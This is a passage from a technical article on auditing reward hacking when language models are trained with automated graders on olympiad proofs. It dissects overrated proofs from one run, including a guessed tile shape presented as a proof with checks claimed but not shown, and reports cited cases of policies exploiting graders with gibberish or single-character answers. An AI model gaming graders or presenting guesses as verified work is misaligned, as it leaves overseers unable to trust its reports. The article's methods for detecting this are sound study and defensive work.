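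The policy answered yes. It assigned the boxes weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and considered the weighted total of the coins, which starts at 63. It correctly observed that moves of the first kind never change this total and derived the right formula for the effect of a swap. It then asserted that swaps can adjust the total to any large enough integer, but proving this is the main difficulty of the problem. To support the claim, it tested the target for divisibility obstacles with a few small numbers such as 4, 7 and 31, found none, and concluded that the target was reachable.

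The re-grader gave this 0.05. Two of its objections are sound: the policy never proved that it could adjust the total freely, and failing to find an obstacle doesn't prove that a sequence of moves exists. But its verdict also gave the correct answer as no, on the grounds that a weighted sum of the coins keeps the same remainder on division by 2011 because 2<sup>5</sup> leaves a remainder of −1. In fact, 2<sup>5</sup> leaves a remainder of 32, and the sum's remainder can change. For example, if the first move takes a coin from the fourth box and swaps the fifth and sixth, which hold one coin each, the sum drops by 8, or by 4 if the weights run in the opposite direction.

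The correct answer is yes. Zantema (2011), who proposed the problem, gives a proof in *A problem from IMO 2010*. He first gathers seven coins in the third box and empties the others. Repeated doubling and swapping then brings the number of coins in the fourth box to a tower of seven 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on), which is more than the target requires. With the fifth and sixth boxes empty, a swap only removes a coin from the fourth, so he can discard coins until exactly a quarter of the target is left. Moving these coins through the fifth box to the sixth doubles their number twice. The policy's proof contains nothing like this, so a low mark is still reasonable.

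Chen and colleagues repeat the re-grader's mistake in their discussion, stating that the correct answer is no. The re-grader had the reference solution, so either the reference gave the right answer and the re-grader contradicted it, or the reference gave the wrong one and the training grader awarded full marks to a proof that reached the opposite conclusion. Because the re-grader treated no as the correct answer, it might also have failed a complete proof of yes, which would make the audit results too pessimistic.

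The proof is an odd example of length bias because it has only 5,255 visible characters, about half the length that proofs reached in the run. Chen and colleagues point to the hidden thinking, which is more than 20 times as long. But in the scoring procedure the post describes for M3, the software removes the thinking before the grader sees the proof. If the M2 run did the same, the length of the thinking could not have influenced the grader directly.

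### The tile with no picture

For format hacking, Chen and colleagues chose a problem about covering a rectangular floor with tiles, each made of four unit squares. The question is whether the tiles can cover every square the same number of times on a 2004 by 2006 floor and on a 2005 by 2006 floor. The figure showing the tile's shape was missing from the training data.

The policy noticed this and guessed. After considering the shapes that four joined squares can form, it chose a two-by-two block because that gives the simple rule that both sides of the floor must be even. Under this rule, the answer is yes for the first floor and no for the second. It dismissed several other shapes, saying it had checked them through "dual-colorings and system analysis", but didn't show any of this work. The training grader gave the proof 1.0, and the re-grader gave it 0.1.

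One of the policy's stated reasons is also false. It ruled out the straight tile, four squares in a row, because it claimed this tile could evenly cover any floor with sides longer than 3. The tile can't evenly cover the 2005 by 2006 floor. If you colour the squares along the diagonals in four repeating colours, a straight tile always covers one square of each colour, but two of the colours have one more square each than the other two. Straight tiles do fit the 2004 by 2006 floor exactly, so they give the same pair of answers as the block, and the policy had no basis for choosing between them.

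The problem seems to be a garbled version of one from Vietnam. The version in *2006 Vietnam National Olympiad* (2020), from the problem-solving site Art of Problem Solving, has the same two sizes, but solvers place marbles in four squares at a time, in any of four pictured arrangements. "Marble tiles" may be a mistranslation. The four pictures can't all show two-by-two blocks, because a two-by-two block looks the same however one turns it. If this is the original, the policy solved a different problem.

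Chen and colleagues attribute the full marks to the proof's polished layout. That is possible, but the text that the policy received was missing a figure, and nobody could have proved the intended statement without it. The task was therefore partly at fault, and an untrained model that guessed the same shape might have earned the same score. Training on such problems can still teach a model to present guesses as proofs, since doing so may earn points that admitting the figure is missing would not.

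### The blocking game

The example of judge-specific preference is a proof for Problem 4 of the 2019 Balkan Mathematical Olympiad. Anna's token starts at the centre of a square grid, 2,019 steps from each side. In each round, Bob deletes up to two points on every side, and then Anna moves the token exactly three steps. She wins if the token reaches a side at a point Bob has not deleted. The question is whether she has a winning strategy.

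She doesn't, and the policy's final answer was also no. (In the paper's shortened version, "Player A" deletes the points, so the answer seems to contradict the proof.) The policy's proof was a counting argument. Anna can't reach a side before round 673, by which time Bob can delete 1,346 points on each side. According to the proof, she never threatens more than seven points at once, so Bob has plenty of deletions to stop her.

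The argument leaves out that Bob has to delete the right points, while Anna can change direction in response. Rowland (2019), in *Balkan Mathematical Olympiad 2019*, gives a strategy that deals with this. Bob starts by deleting every third point along the side. When Anna threatens three neighbouring points, one is already gone, and he can delete the other two in a single turn. When she gets close enough to threaten five, at most two are left for him to delete. The timing works because 2,019 is a multiple of three and Anna moves three steps at a time.

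Rowland adds, leaving the proof as an exercise, that Anna wins on grids of every other size. This result shows the flaw in the policy's argument. If the sides were 2,020 steps away, Bob's deletions would still easily outnumber Anna's threats, so the same counting would prove a false statement. The policy's final check is also wrong, because the policy says there that the token is still far from the boundary after 2,019 rounds, although it had calculated earlier that the token could be three steps away by round 673.

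Here the re-grader gave the proof 0.1 because the policy never showed that the blocking player could answer every path, and that judgment holds up. But one overrated proof can't establish that the policy had learned what this particular grader rewards, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is hard to demonstrate with a single rollout. The high score also has a simpler possible explanation. The policy's final answer was right both here and in the coin problem, and a grader whose rubric is based on a correct solution may be lenient towards a proof that reaches the expected answer.

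### Was the expert judge a person?

Chen and colleagues don't say whether a person or a model re-marked the 30 proofs, but their wording suggests a model. They write that they "prompted" the expert judge and condensed its "structured response", and the other judges in the paper's training system are language models. The expert judge's errors also suggest a model. Someone qualified to mark olympiad proofs is unlikely to claim that 32 leaves a remainder of −1 when divided by 2011, and the verdict on the Russian problem also contains an arithmetic slip.

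The blog post's "oracle scorer" is probably a model as well. Tracking a rate of about 3% during a run requires marking hundreds of proofs at each point, which would be a very large job for experts. The word "oracle" can also refer to a model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of graders in mathematical training, uses it for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which re-marked responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Chen and colleagues don't make clear whether their oracle scorer and their expert judge are the same.

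The paper does not support two claims made in a second-hand account, the podcast *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026). A speaker there describes the judge as "an independent human expert" and the improvement during training as "all of it fake". Chen and colleagues publish no average of the re-grader's scores over time, so the policy may have improved on some problems while it learned to exploit the grader on others.

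The identity of the re-grader matters less for the three proofs above, since anyone can check that they have serious gaps, than for the rest of the audit. The re-grader labelled all four printed proofs incorrect. The paper prints none of the 15 proofs that the re-grader labelled partially correct, and a single mistaken objection could have led it to give a correct proof that label.

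## What can a second automated grader reveal?

The strongest evidence from the M2 run came from scoring the same proofs with both the training grader and a re-grader. If the re-grader is a language model, a team can repeat this comparison (discrepancy analysis) at every stage of training. It can show when the two graders start to disagree, but not which one is right.

### Running the comparison

1. Fix a set of problems before training, preferably ones the policy won't train on. If the problems change between measurements, the scores may change only because of their difficulty.
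2. Sample several proofs of each problem from the untrained model and from checkpoints spread over the run, with the same settings each time. Keep all of them, not only those with high scores.
3. Score every proof with the training grader, exactly as in training, and then with the re-grader, which should not see the first score.
4. Plot both average scores against the training step.

If the curves rise together, the policy's proofs are also scoring higher with a grader it wasn't trained against. If the training grader's curve rises while the re-grader's levels off or falls, the policy is probably learning something that only the training grader rewards. Two graders rarely give identical scores even on the untrained model's proofs, so a gap between the curves is suspicious mainly when it grows.

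*Rubric Dropout* (2026) follows a similar procedure every 20 training steps, using a stronger re-grader from a different model family. It also tracks the reward that training optimises, because a method that appears to prevent hacking might keep the two graders' scores close only by slowing training.

### Three measures of disagreement

Let *s*<sub>i</sub> be the training grader's score for proof *i*, *t*<sub>i</sub> the re-grader's score, and *n* the number of proofs from one checkpoint. The mean gap is the average discrepancy:

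mean gap = (1/*n*) Σ (*s*<sub>i</sub> − *t*<sub>i</sub>).

The mean gap between the two graders' scores is easy to plot, but overrated and underrated proofs cancel out. If the training grader scores half the proofs 0.4 higher than the second grader does and the other half 0.4 lower, the mean gap is zero.

The other two measures count bad overratings, meaning proofs that score high in training and low with the re-grader. The joint rate is the number of such proofs as a share of all proofs. The conditional rate is the same number as a share of high-scored proofs only. Therefore

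joint rate = share of proofs scored high × conditional rate.

For the M2 run, Chen and colleagues report a joint rate, which they call the "false-positive rate", but no conditional rate. The table shows two ways the joint rate could have risen from 2.9% to 8.0%. Everything in it except the joint rates is hypothetical.

| | Proofs scored high | Conditional rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 20% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
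| Late, if high scores became more common | 55% | 14.5% | 8.0% |
| Late, if high scores became less reliable | 20% | 40% | 8.0% |

The published figures don't show whether high scores became more common during training, less reliable, or some of both. If they only became more common, a high score would be as trustworthy at the end as at the start. If they only became less reliable, the policy would earn no more high scores than before, but nearly three times as many would be undeserved.

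A constant conditional rate doesn't rule out hacking, though. Suppose high scores became more common, and every proof without a high score deserved a low one. Then 82.9% of all proofs were bad early in training and 53% were bad late in training. The training grader gave high scores to 3.5% of the bad proofs early on (2.9 out of 82.9) and to 15% of them late (8 out of 53). That share rose even though the conditional rate did not change. As before, whether this is hacking depends on whether the late bad proofs are simply better than the early ones.

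A team can avoid the ambiguity by publishing how many proofs at each checkpoint received each combination of high, medium and low scores from the two graders. Readers can then calculate any of these rates.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports two rates. The first is the share of all outputs that a second automated grader classifies as hacking. The second is the same share among only the outputs that the training reward ranks above those of the model before reinforcement learning. If the second rate is higher, the gains in reward are concentrated on hacked outputs.

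### Experiments with known answers

On math problems with short answers, researchers can compare the training grader with a far more reliable reference. Two such studies show how the two sets of scores diverge during training, though neither study involves proofs.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on problems with known answers. A program compared each response with the answer key, and a small language model then checked the responses that the program rejected. One run used this small model as it was, and another used a version that the researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The re-grader was GPT-4o, whose judgments on 1,000 ordinary responses agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators (a kappa of 0.93).

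With the fine-tuned checker, the training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the reward rose sharply, and GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end of training. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The two scores stayed close in the run with the original small model and in a run that used only the program.

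The fine-tuned grader that failed had done better than the original small model in tests before training, so a team that relied on those tests would have chosen it. On responses that the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the small model recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

The original small model was also vulnerable. It accepted empty symbols 24% of the time when the researchers attacked it with them. They suspect their policy was too weak to find this vulnerability. A flat gap therefore shows only that this policy has not exploited the grader, and a stronger policy still might.

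*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a program that checked final answers as the re-grader in its word-problem experiments. Although the training grader could see the correct answer, the accuracy of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on test problems fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% afterwards. The accuracy of a policy with 0.5 billion parameters rose from 3.0% to an early peak, then fell to 20.7% by the end of training. Testing only the first and last checkpoints would have shown a sevenfold improvement and missed the decline. These runs used none of the constraints on training updates that the paper tests as remedies.

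A proof also requires valid reasons, which a check of the final answer does not test. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (V and Gandhudi, 2026) introduces a task where a program can check reasons exactly. The model decides whether access-control rules permit a request and cites the facts that justify its decision. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the program can list every minimal set of facts sufficient for each decision. V and Gandhudi could predict what kind of failure a run would produce by auditing only the training verifier and running a short pilot. No such program exists for ordinary proofs, so any re-grader for them will be fallible.

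### Grader failure and rubric failure

A policy can exploit a grader that misapplies the rubric or satisfy a rubric that leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these failures on medical and science questions by changing what the re-graders receive. The re-graders were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from different model families.

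To find grader failures, the researchers gave the panel the same rubrics as the training grader. The share of undeserved points mentioned earlier covers only newly awarded points. It probably understates the errors, because a point counted as undeserved only if all three re-graders rejected it.

With the weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, the rate of undeserved points rose in science too, from 63% to 75%. With a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15 and 21% in medicine and between 19 and 28% in science. Better grading therefore reduced undeserved points but did not eliminate them.

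Both graders made similar kinds of mistakes. In about a third of them, the grader gave credit for a requirement with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In another third, it treated something unstated as if it were in the answer. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a loose match of topic instead of the specific claim. All three have obvious counterparts in grading proofs, such as giving credit for a lemma when the proof never checks one of its hypotheses.

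To find rubric failures, the researchers had the panel compare answers from the trained and untrained models, first with the rubric and then without it. For the medical policy trained with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding faults. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and much wordier. A re-grader using the same rubric would have missed most of this.

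For proofs, a re-grader without the rubric could check only whether the argument proves the theorem. Unlike the panel, it shouldn't mark proofs down for length or style, because a valid proof can be tedious. But Ma and colleagues found that graders without a rubric tend to overrate weak proofs, so it is safer to re-grade proofs both with and without the rubric and examine those where the verdicts differ.

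The same researchers also tested a warning sign that needs no second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers per question, and measured how much less probability the policy assigned to those answers when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write answers that meet the rubric. In the runs with the weak grader, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training score did not indicate a problem. Nobody has yet shown that this method works for proofs, and it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

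### Blind spots that graders share

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the closest published comparisons for proofs. It describes how NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model for olympiad problems, using 9,597 proof problems and a reward that followed the design of DeepSeekMath-V2. During training, GPT-5.5 graded the policy's proofs of 133 other problems, and the scores it gave rose along with the reward. This is encouraging, but the scores and the reward cover different problems, and the paper reports no joint or conditional rates for the two graders' verdicts.

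Graders can agree and still be wrong, as happened with proofs from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). NVIDIA's system searched for proofs using two trained checkpoints of its own model as graders. Official markers gave its submissions 30 points out of 42, while the internal graders estimated about 32. After the contest, NVIDIA's team had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 mark the proofs, and their total was also about 32, too high by nearly the same amount.

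The whole excess came from two problems on which the official markers gave one point each. Two points out of 42 is a small error, but the models gave those two problems about four points in total where the markers gave two. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the error to a "shared blind spot". Part of the reason may be that neither the internal graders nor the jury had a reference solution or the official marking scheme. The system searched for proofs that the internal graders rated highly, with no training during the contest. Training a policy against such graders would also reward it for producing proofs that they overrate.

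Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. If every pair of judges has the same correlation *ρ*, a common formula for the effective number of votes from *k* judges is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

If nine judges provide two effective votes, their correlation *ρ* would be about 0.44. Under this formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would provide only 1/*ρ*, or about 2.3, effective votes.

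Graders from different model families still catch some errors that related graders all miss. In Moshkov and colleagues' audit of 300 proofs, three versions of Nemotron each judged every proof eight times. All 24 judgments gave full marks to one proof that an outside jury marked 0. The proof claimed that a certain value was optimal, but an explicit counterexample refutes that claim.

Related graders also differ in how many of each other's errors they catch. One fine-tuned version of Nemotron accepted eight proofs that the jury considered incorrect. A version trained by reinforcement learning rejected six of these, while the original model rejected two. Before choosing a re-grader, a team can check how many of the training grader's known false positives each candidate rejects.

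A second grader's instructions matter as well as its model. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes proofs of research-level problems. In early versions, the same model wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls, and it often missed subtle flaws. In the later design, the checker first looks at the problem statement, citations and overall structure, then goes through the argument step by step. With GPT-5.5 as both writer and checker, this version accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts accepted all 17. Even if the checker's acceptances were wrong 16% of the time, it would still get 17 right in a row about one time in twenty, so the result does not rule out a substantial error rate. An and colleagues also did not train the writer against the checker.

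### Re-graders that are stricter or wrong

Some discrepancies are the re-grader's errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming tasks in which about 15% of a model's programs passed the original tests but failed a larger set. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. Strict re-grading of proofs has the same problem if it fails a proof for omitting a routine step.

It might seem that a consistently strict re-grader adds a constant to the gap, which an auditor could ignore. This is usually false. Suppose a grader accepts a share *f* of wrong proofs and rejects a share *m* of correct ones. If a share *c* of the policy's proofs is correct, the grader accepts

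*f* + (1 − *f* − *m*)*c*

of all proofs. This is the model of grading errors that Gupta and Joshi use. As the policy improves, acceptance rises by (1 − *f* − *m*) for every unit of *c*, so a grader that rejects many correct proofs registers less of the improvement.

NVIDIA's search used a strict grader, a pair of trained checkpoints that accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it full marks. In the 300-proof audit, this grader accepted 1.1% of the proofs that the outside jury judged incorrect and rejected 81.3% of those the jury judged correct. The table shows what would happen if a re-grader with these error rates checked a training grader whose acceptance rates stay fixed at 10% for incorrect proofs and 90% for correct ones.

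| Policy is right | Training grader accepts | Strict re-grader accepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 2% | 12 points |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

The gap more than triples although the policy has only become better at mathematics. The training grader is no easier to fool than before.

Calibration can correct for this. People mark a sample of the proofs, and the auditor uses their marks to estimate *f* and *m* for the re-grader. If the re-grader accepts a share *a* of all proofs, the estimated share of correct ones is

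*c* = (*a* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

In the second row of the table, this gives (0.099 − 0.011) / 0.176 = 50%, the correct value. But because the denominator is small, an error of one percentage point in *a* changes the estimate by almost six points. NVIDIA's rule suits a search, where accepting one wrong proof can end work on a problem. For measuring progress, a re-grader that rejects fewer correct proofs would give a steadier estimate, even if it accepted a few more wrong ones.

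The correction also assumes that the re-grader's error rates stay the same, and they may not. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference solutions whose rate of correct rejections fell from 68% to 17% as the models that wrote the solutions became stronger. If a re-grader weakens like this during a training run, its curve will rise along with the training grader's and hide the hacking. The calibration sample should therefore include proofs from late checkpoints. GPT-4o's excellent agreement with people was measured on ordinary responses, but in another study in the survey, GPT-4o accepted responses made up of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase 14.6% of the time on average.

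Problems with known final answers offer an easy additional check. A solution with the wrong final answer is wrong however convincing it reads, so a re-grader that accepts it has made a mistake. The check misses wrong proofs that reach the right answer, but it can expose a grader that judges by style. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, reinforcement learning improved graders' results on marked proofs but did not make their acceptances more reliable on final-answer problems. The NVIDIA team took this as a sign that graders often reward style or procedure over valid mathematics.

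A re-grader's written objections are also worth checking, because its scores alone can't reveal a mistake like the one in the M2 coin problem, where the re-grader had the wrong answer. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which tested several models on the 2026 IMO problems, a leading model other than the proof's author audited each run, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. A reviewer can go straight to the relevant step when an audit identifies a specific error, but still has to read the whole proof when the audit finds nothing wrong.

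## How should people re-grade the proofs?

Expert marking is slow, so a human audit usually covers a few dozen of the many thousands of proofs a training run produces. The conclusions a team can draw from the audit depend mainly on how it picks those proofs and what the markers know about them.

### Which proofs to mark

A random sample of a checkpoint's proofs gives an unbiased estimate of how many are wrong. Shao and colleagues, for example, drew proofs at random across different types of problem when they collected expert marks to train their first grader. But random sampling wastes effort in an audit of reward hacking, because if 3% of all proofs are wrong but scored high, a random hundred will contain only about three of them.

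A team can instead divide the proofs into groups and draw a random sample from each. Grouping by score range is useful because a successful exploit must have a high score. The sample still needs some low-scoring proofs, because estimating the share of wrong proofs the grader accepts requires knowing how many wrong proofs it rejects. Alternatively, the team can group proofs by whether the training grader and an automated re-grader agree.

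Sampling disputed proofs more heavily finds exploits quickly but makes them look more common than they are. Suppose the training grader accepted 10,000 proofs from a late checkpoint, and an automated re-grader accepts 9,200 and rejects 800. People then grade 100 proofs from each group.

| Group | Proofs | Marked by people | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grader also accepts | 9,200 | 100 | 8 | 736 |
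| Re-grader rejects | 800 | 100 | 50 | 400 |

People found 58 of the 200 marked proofs wrong, or 29%. That isn't an estimate for all 10,000, because disputed proofs make up half of the sample but only 8% of the whole. The correct estimate weights each group by its real size:

estimated share = Σ *W*<sub>h</sub> *p*<sub>h</sub> = 0.92 × 8% + 0.08 × 50% = 11.4%,

where *W*<sub>h</sub> is group *h*'s share of all the proofs and *p*<sub>h</sub> is the share of its marked proofs that people found wrong. A team that marked only the disputed proofs would have missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones.

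The 11.4% estimate has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points. Nearly all of that error comes from the 100 agreed proofs, which represent 9,200. Marking 172 agreed proofs and 28 disputed ones would reduce the margin to about four points for the same amount of work. A team that only wants examples of exploits should concentrate on disputed proofs instead.

Weighting works only if the team knows how likely each proof was to enter the sample. The audit in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) lacks this information. The researchers tested whether AI agents exploit flaws planted in machine-learning tasks, and had two language models judge which of 1,258 runs were reward hacking. People then labelled 31 runs through a blind interface. The researchers chose mostly difficult cases for this audit, especially ones where the two judges disagreed, and they warn that the result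 is not an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy.

Excluding unclear labels left 25 runs, and each judge matched the human label on 19 of them (76%). The judges disagreed on only two of the 25 (8%), close to their 6.4% disagreement rate across all runs, so weighting by disagreement still gives about 76%. Weighting can't remove the bias, because the cases where the judges agreed may also have been unusually difficult. Both judges contradicted the human label on five of the 23 cases where they agreed, so agreement between two automated graders is a poor reason to leave a proof out of an audit.

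### What to hide from the markers

Markers who know that a proof received full marks, or that it comes from late in training, may read it more generously or more suspiciously. So they should get the proofs in random order, without the grader's score, the checkpoint number or anyone else's comments.

A proof's style can still reveal which checkpoint wrote it. Most late proofs in the M2 run opened with "We are given", so a marker would soon learn to recognise them. A simple script can remove headings and stock openings. Using a language model for this is riskier, because it may repair a gap in the proof while tidying the text. After the marking, the team can test the blinding by asking the markers to guess which proofs came from the trained model. The blinding has failed if their guesses are much better than chance.

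Automated comments are harder to give up because they save time. As proofs became more difficult to mark, Shao and colleagues generated several grader analyses of each one to point human reviewers to possible errors, arguing that checking a reported error is easier than finding one unaided. But a reviewer who starts from these analyses may miss whatever the grader missed. Reviewers can avoid this by recording one verdict before reading the automated comments and another afterwards. The difference between the two verdicts also shows how much the comments influenced the reviewer.

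### How many markers, and which marking scheme

Ma et al. and Ospanov et al. found that expert markers often differ by about a point out of seven. If two people mark each proof independently, the team can measure this disagreement.

Marking everything twice has a cost, however. Let σ<sub>p</sub>² be the variance in quality between proofs and σ<sub>m</sub>² the variance that a marker's inconsistency adds. If *m* people mark each of *n* proofs, the average mark has variance

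(σ<sub>p</sub>² + σ<sub>m</sub>²/*m*) / *n*.

If there is time for *T* = *nm* markings in total, this variance equals (*m*σ<sub>p</sub>² + σ<sub>m</sub>²)/*T*, which is smallest when *m* = 1. So marking more proofs once gives a better estimate of the average than marking fewer proofs twice. A reasonable compromise is to have a second person mark a random quarter of the sample, plus every proof the team intends to present as an exploit.

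Markers should record separately how many points a proof earns under the training grader's rubric and whether it proves the statement. An audit by Qu and colleagues shows what happens when markers combine these judgments. For Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the rubric awarded a point for restating the problem in terms of permutations, but the human evaluator gave 0 because they considered this too trivial. The evaluator was disagreeing with the rubric, which the automated grader had followed. The evaluator rejected another proof partly for lacking "interesting insights", which has no bearing on whether a proof is valid.

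For the second question, a coarse scale is enough, such as the three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) that Shao and colleagues' experts used. In an audit, markers should also identify the first failed step that the conclusion depends on. This makes disputes easier to settle, because a third person can examine one step instead of weighing two overall impressions.

Some proofs will remain in dispute, and dropping them can distort the result. The BaitBench figure of 19 out of 25 leaves out six unclear cases. A judge's accuracy would be 61% if all six counted against it and 81% if all six counted in its favour. Reporting both figures is more informative than reporting 76% alone. Shao and colleagues' later automated labelling procedure discards some uncertain proofs and sends others to experts. Discarding them may be fine when the aim is clean training data, but in an audit it could remove the proofs whose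 errors are hardest to find.

### Comparing early and late proofs with the same score

Re-grading only proofs from late in training shows how much the grader overrates them, but not whether training made this worse. To find out, the team can pick, for each problem, one proof from before training and one from after it that the training grader scored the same, say 6 out of 7. People then mark both without knowing which is which. If they give the earlier proofs 4.5 on average and the later ones 3, the grader overrates the later proofs more. A general tendency to overrate proofs can't explain the difference, because it affects both sets.

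For *n* pairs, let *d*<sub>i</sub> be the human mark of the late proof in pair *i* minus that of the early one. The 95% interval for the average change is roughly

mean of *d* ± 1.96 *s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose there are 30 pairs, the human mark falls by 1.5 points on average, and *s* is 3. The interval then runs from a fall of 0.4 to a fall of 2.6, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

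A team can use the same quantities to calculate how many pairs it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size Δ, it needs about 7.8*s*²/Δ² pairs. With *s* = 3, that is about 32 pairs for a change of 1.5 points, 71 for one point, and 282 for half a point. An audit of 30 pairs can therefore detect severe hacking but will often miss a mild case.

Matching on the score has drawbacks. Before training, the model may earn a 6 only on easier problems, so there will be few pairs for the hard ones, where hacking can raise the policy's score the most. A falling human mark could also mean that the policy has become worse at mathematics, but then the average training score should have fallen too.

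Real progress can also hide hacking. In the earlier example where the policy learned both better mathematics and how to exploit the grader, a matched comparison of accepted proofs would have shown human marks rising. Steady or rising human marks are therefore weak evidence against hacking. The team can also have people mark low-scoring proofs from both checkpoints to estimate directly how often the grader accepted wrong proofs at each.

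### What thirty proofs can show

In the M2 audit, the re-grader labelled 5 of 30 high-scoring proofs correct, or 17%. If the 30 were a random sample, how far could the true share be from 17%? A common answer is the 95% Wilson interval:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of proofs, and *z* = 1.96. For 5 out of 30, it runs from about 7% to 34%. The audit is therefore precise enough to show that most such proofs were not fully correct, but it can't distinguish one correct proof in ten from one in three.

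The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 3% to 30% here. It fails when the observed share is zero, because the margin of error is then also zero, which would mean that 30 clean proofs guarantee that no proof contains an exploit.

If a share θ of all proofs are exploits, a random sample of *n* proofs contains none with probability (1 − θ)<sup>n</sup>. This probability falls below 5% once θ exceeds 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or about 3/*n*. So an audit that finds no exploits in 30 proofs is still compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. Ruling out a rate above 3% takes about 100 proofs with no exploits, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300.

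These limits hold only if markers recognise every exploit they read. If they catch only 70%, the upper limit after 30 apparently clean proofs rises from 9.5% to 13.6%. A team can estimate the catch rate by mixing in proofs with known errors, like those that Ospanov and colleagues created. But if the planted errors are easier to spot than the policy's own, the estimate will be too high. Adding proofs known to be correct shows how often markers raise false alarms.

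The limits also assume that the proofs are independent, but several attempts at one problem usually aren't, because they may share an approach or be affected by the same faulty rubric. Suppose 30 proofs consist of six attempts at each of five problems, and verdicts on the same problem have a correlation of 0.5. The 30 proofs then carry as much information as about nine independent ones, since 30/(1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 9. Marking one proof for each of 30 problems is therefore better.

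### What published audits found

Besides Qu and colleagues' audit, one other concerns written proofs, in *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026). *H2R* trained models on exam-style problems whose last part usually asks for a proof. OpenAI's o3-mini determined the reward by comparing each response with a human-written solution. By contrast, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to disprove false mathematical statements by giving a counterexample, which a Python program checked.

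| Audit | Written proofs? | Sample | Markers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Yes | Proofs of 14 problems | One, who knew the grader's scores | One large discrepancy |
| Tu and colleagues | Mostly | 20 random responses and 5 disputed ones | Two, blind, marking together | Agreed with the grader on 19 of 20 and 4 of 5 |
| Zouak and colleagues | No, counterexamples | 101 accepted and 76 rejected outputs | One | Upheld 99 acceptances and 74 rejections |
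| Prasad and colleagues | No, machine-learning runs | 31 runs, mostly difficult | People, blind | Each judge matched 19 of 25 clear cases |

Tu and colleagues' audit is the better blinded of the two proof audits. The markers, two of the authors, didn't know the grader's verdict or which version of the training had produced a response. But they marked together, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed with each other. They agreed with the grader on 95% of the 20 random responses, with a Wilson interval of 76% to 99%. Adding the five disputed responses lowers the rate to 92%, but disputed cases then make up a fifth of the sample. If only about five of all 138 responses were disputed, as the paper's description suggests, weighting them by that share gives about 94.5%.

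High agreement is weaker evidence against hacking than it seems. The grader accepted 44 of the 138 responses, so a random 20 would contain about six acceptances. Even if all six were right, up to 39% of accepted responses could still be wrong. Every response also came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the audit can't show what training changed. Re-grading 20 accepted proofs from before training and 20 from after it would have been more informative.

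Zouak and colleagues report no evidence of reward hacking through their verifier. Two of the 101 accepted outputs were wrong. One didn't contradict the false statement's conclusion, and the other relied on a malformed algebraic object. The interval for the share of wrong acceptances is about 0.5% to 7%. There were also two mistaken rejections, both caused by faults in the task. In one, a misleading description of the required format caused a valid counterexample to fail. In the other, the supposedly false statement was true, and the model had correctly answered that no counterexample exists.

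The sample included 31 outputs from before reinforcement learning and 146 from after it, but two wrong acceptances are too few to compare those stages. The result is also weak evidence about proof writing, because the researchers' program tests each condition on a specific object, whereas a language model grading a proof has to follow an argument and notice what is missing. People, too, usually find it easier to check a counterexample than a proof. The researchers acknowledge that they can't report agreement between annotators because they had only one.

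Qu and colleagues had an experienced team member compare the model's proofs with Gemini 3 Pro's scores, and they found no clear evidence of reward hacking against Gemini. But the training rewards came from a different grader, GPT-OSS-20B. If the policy had learned a trick that fooled GPT-OSS-20B but not Gemini, Gemini would have marked those proofs down, the evaluator would have agreed, and the audit would have found no discrepancy. To test for this, people would need to re-grade proofs that GPT-OSS-20B had scored high.

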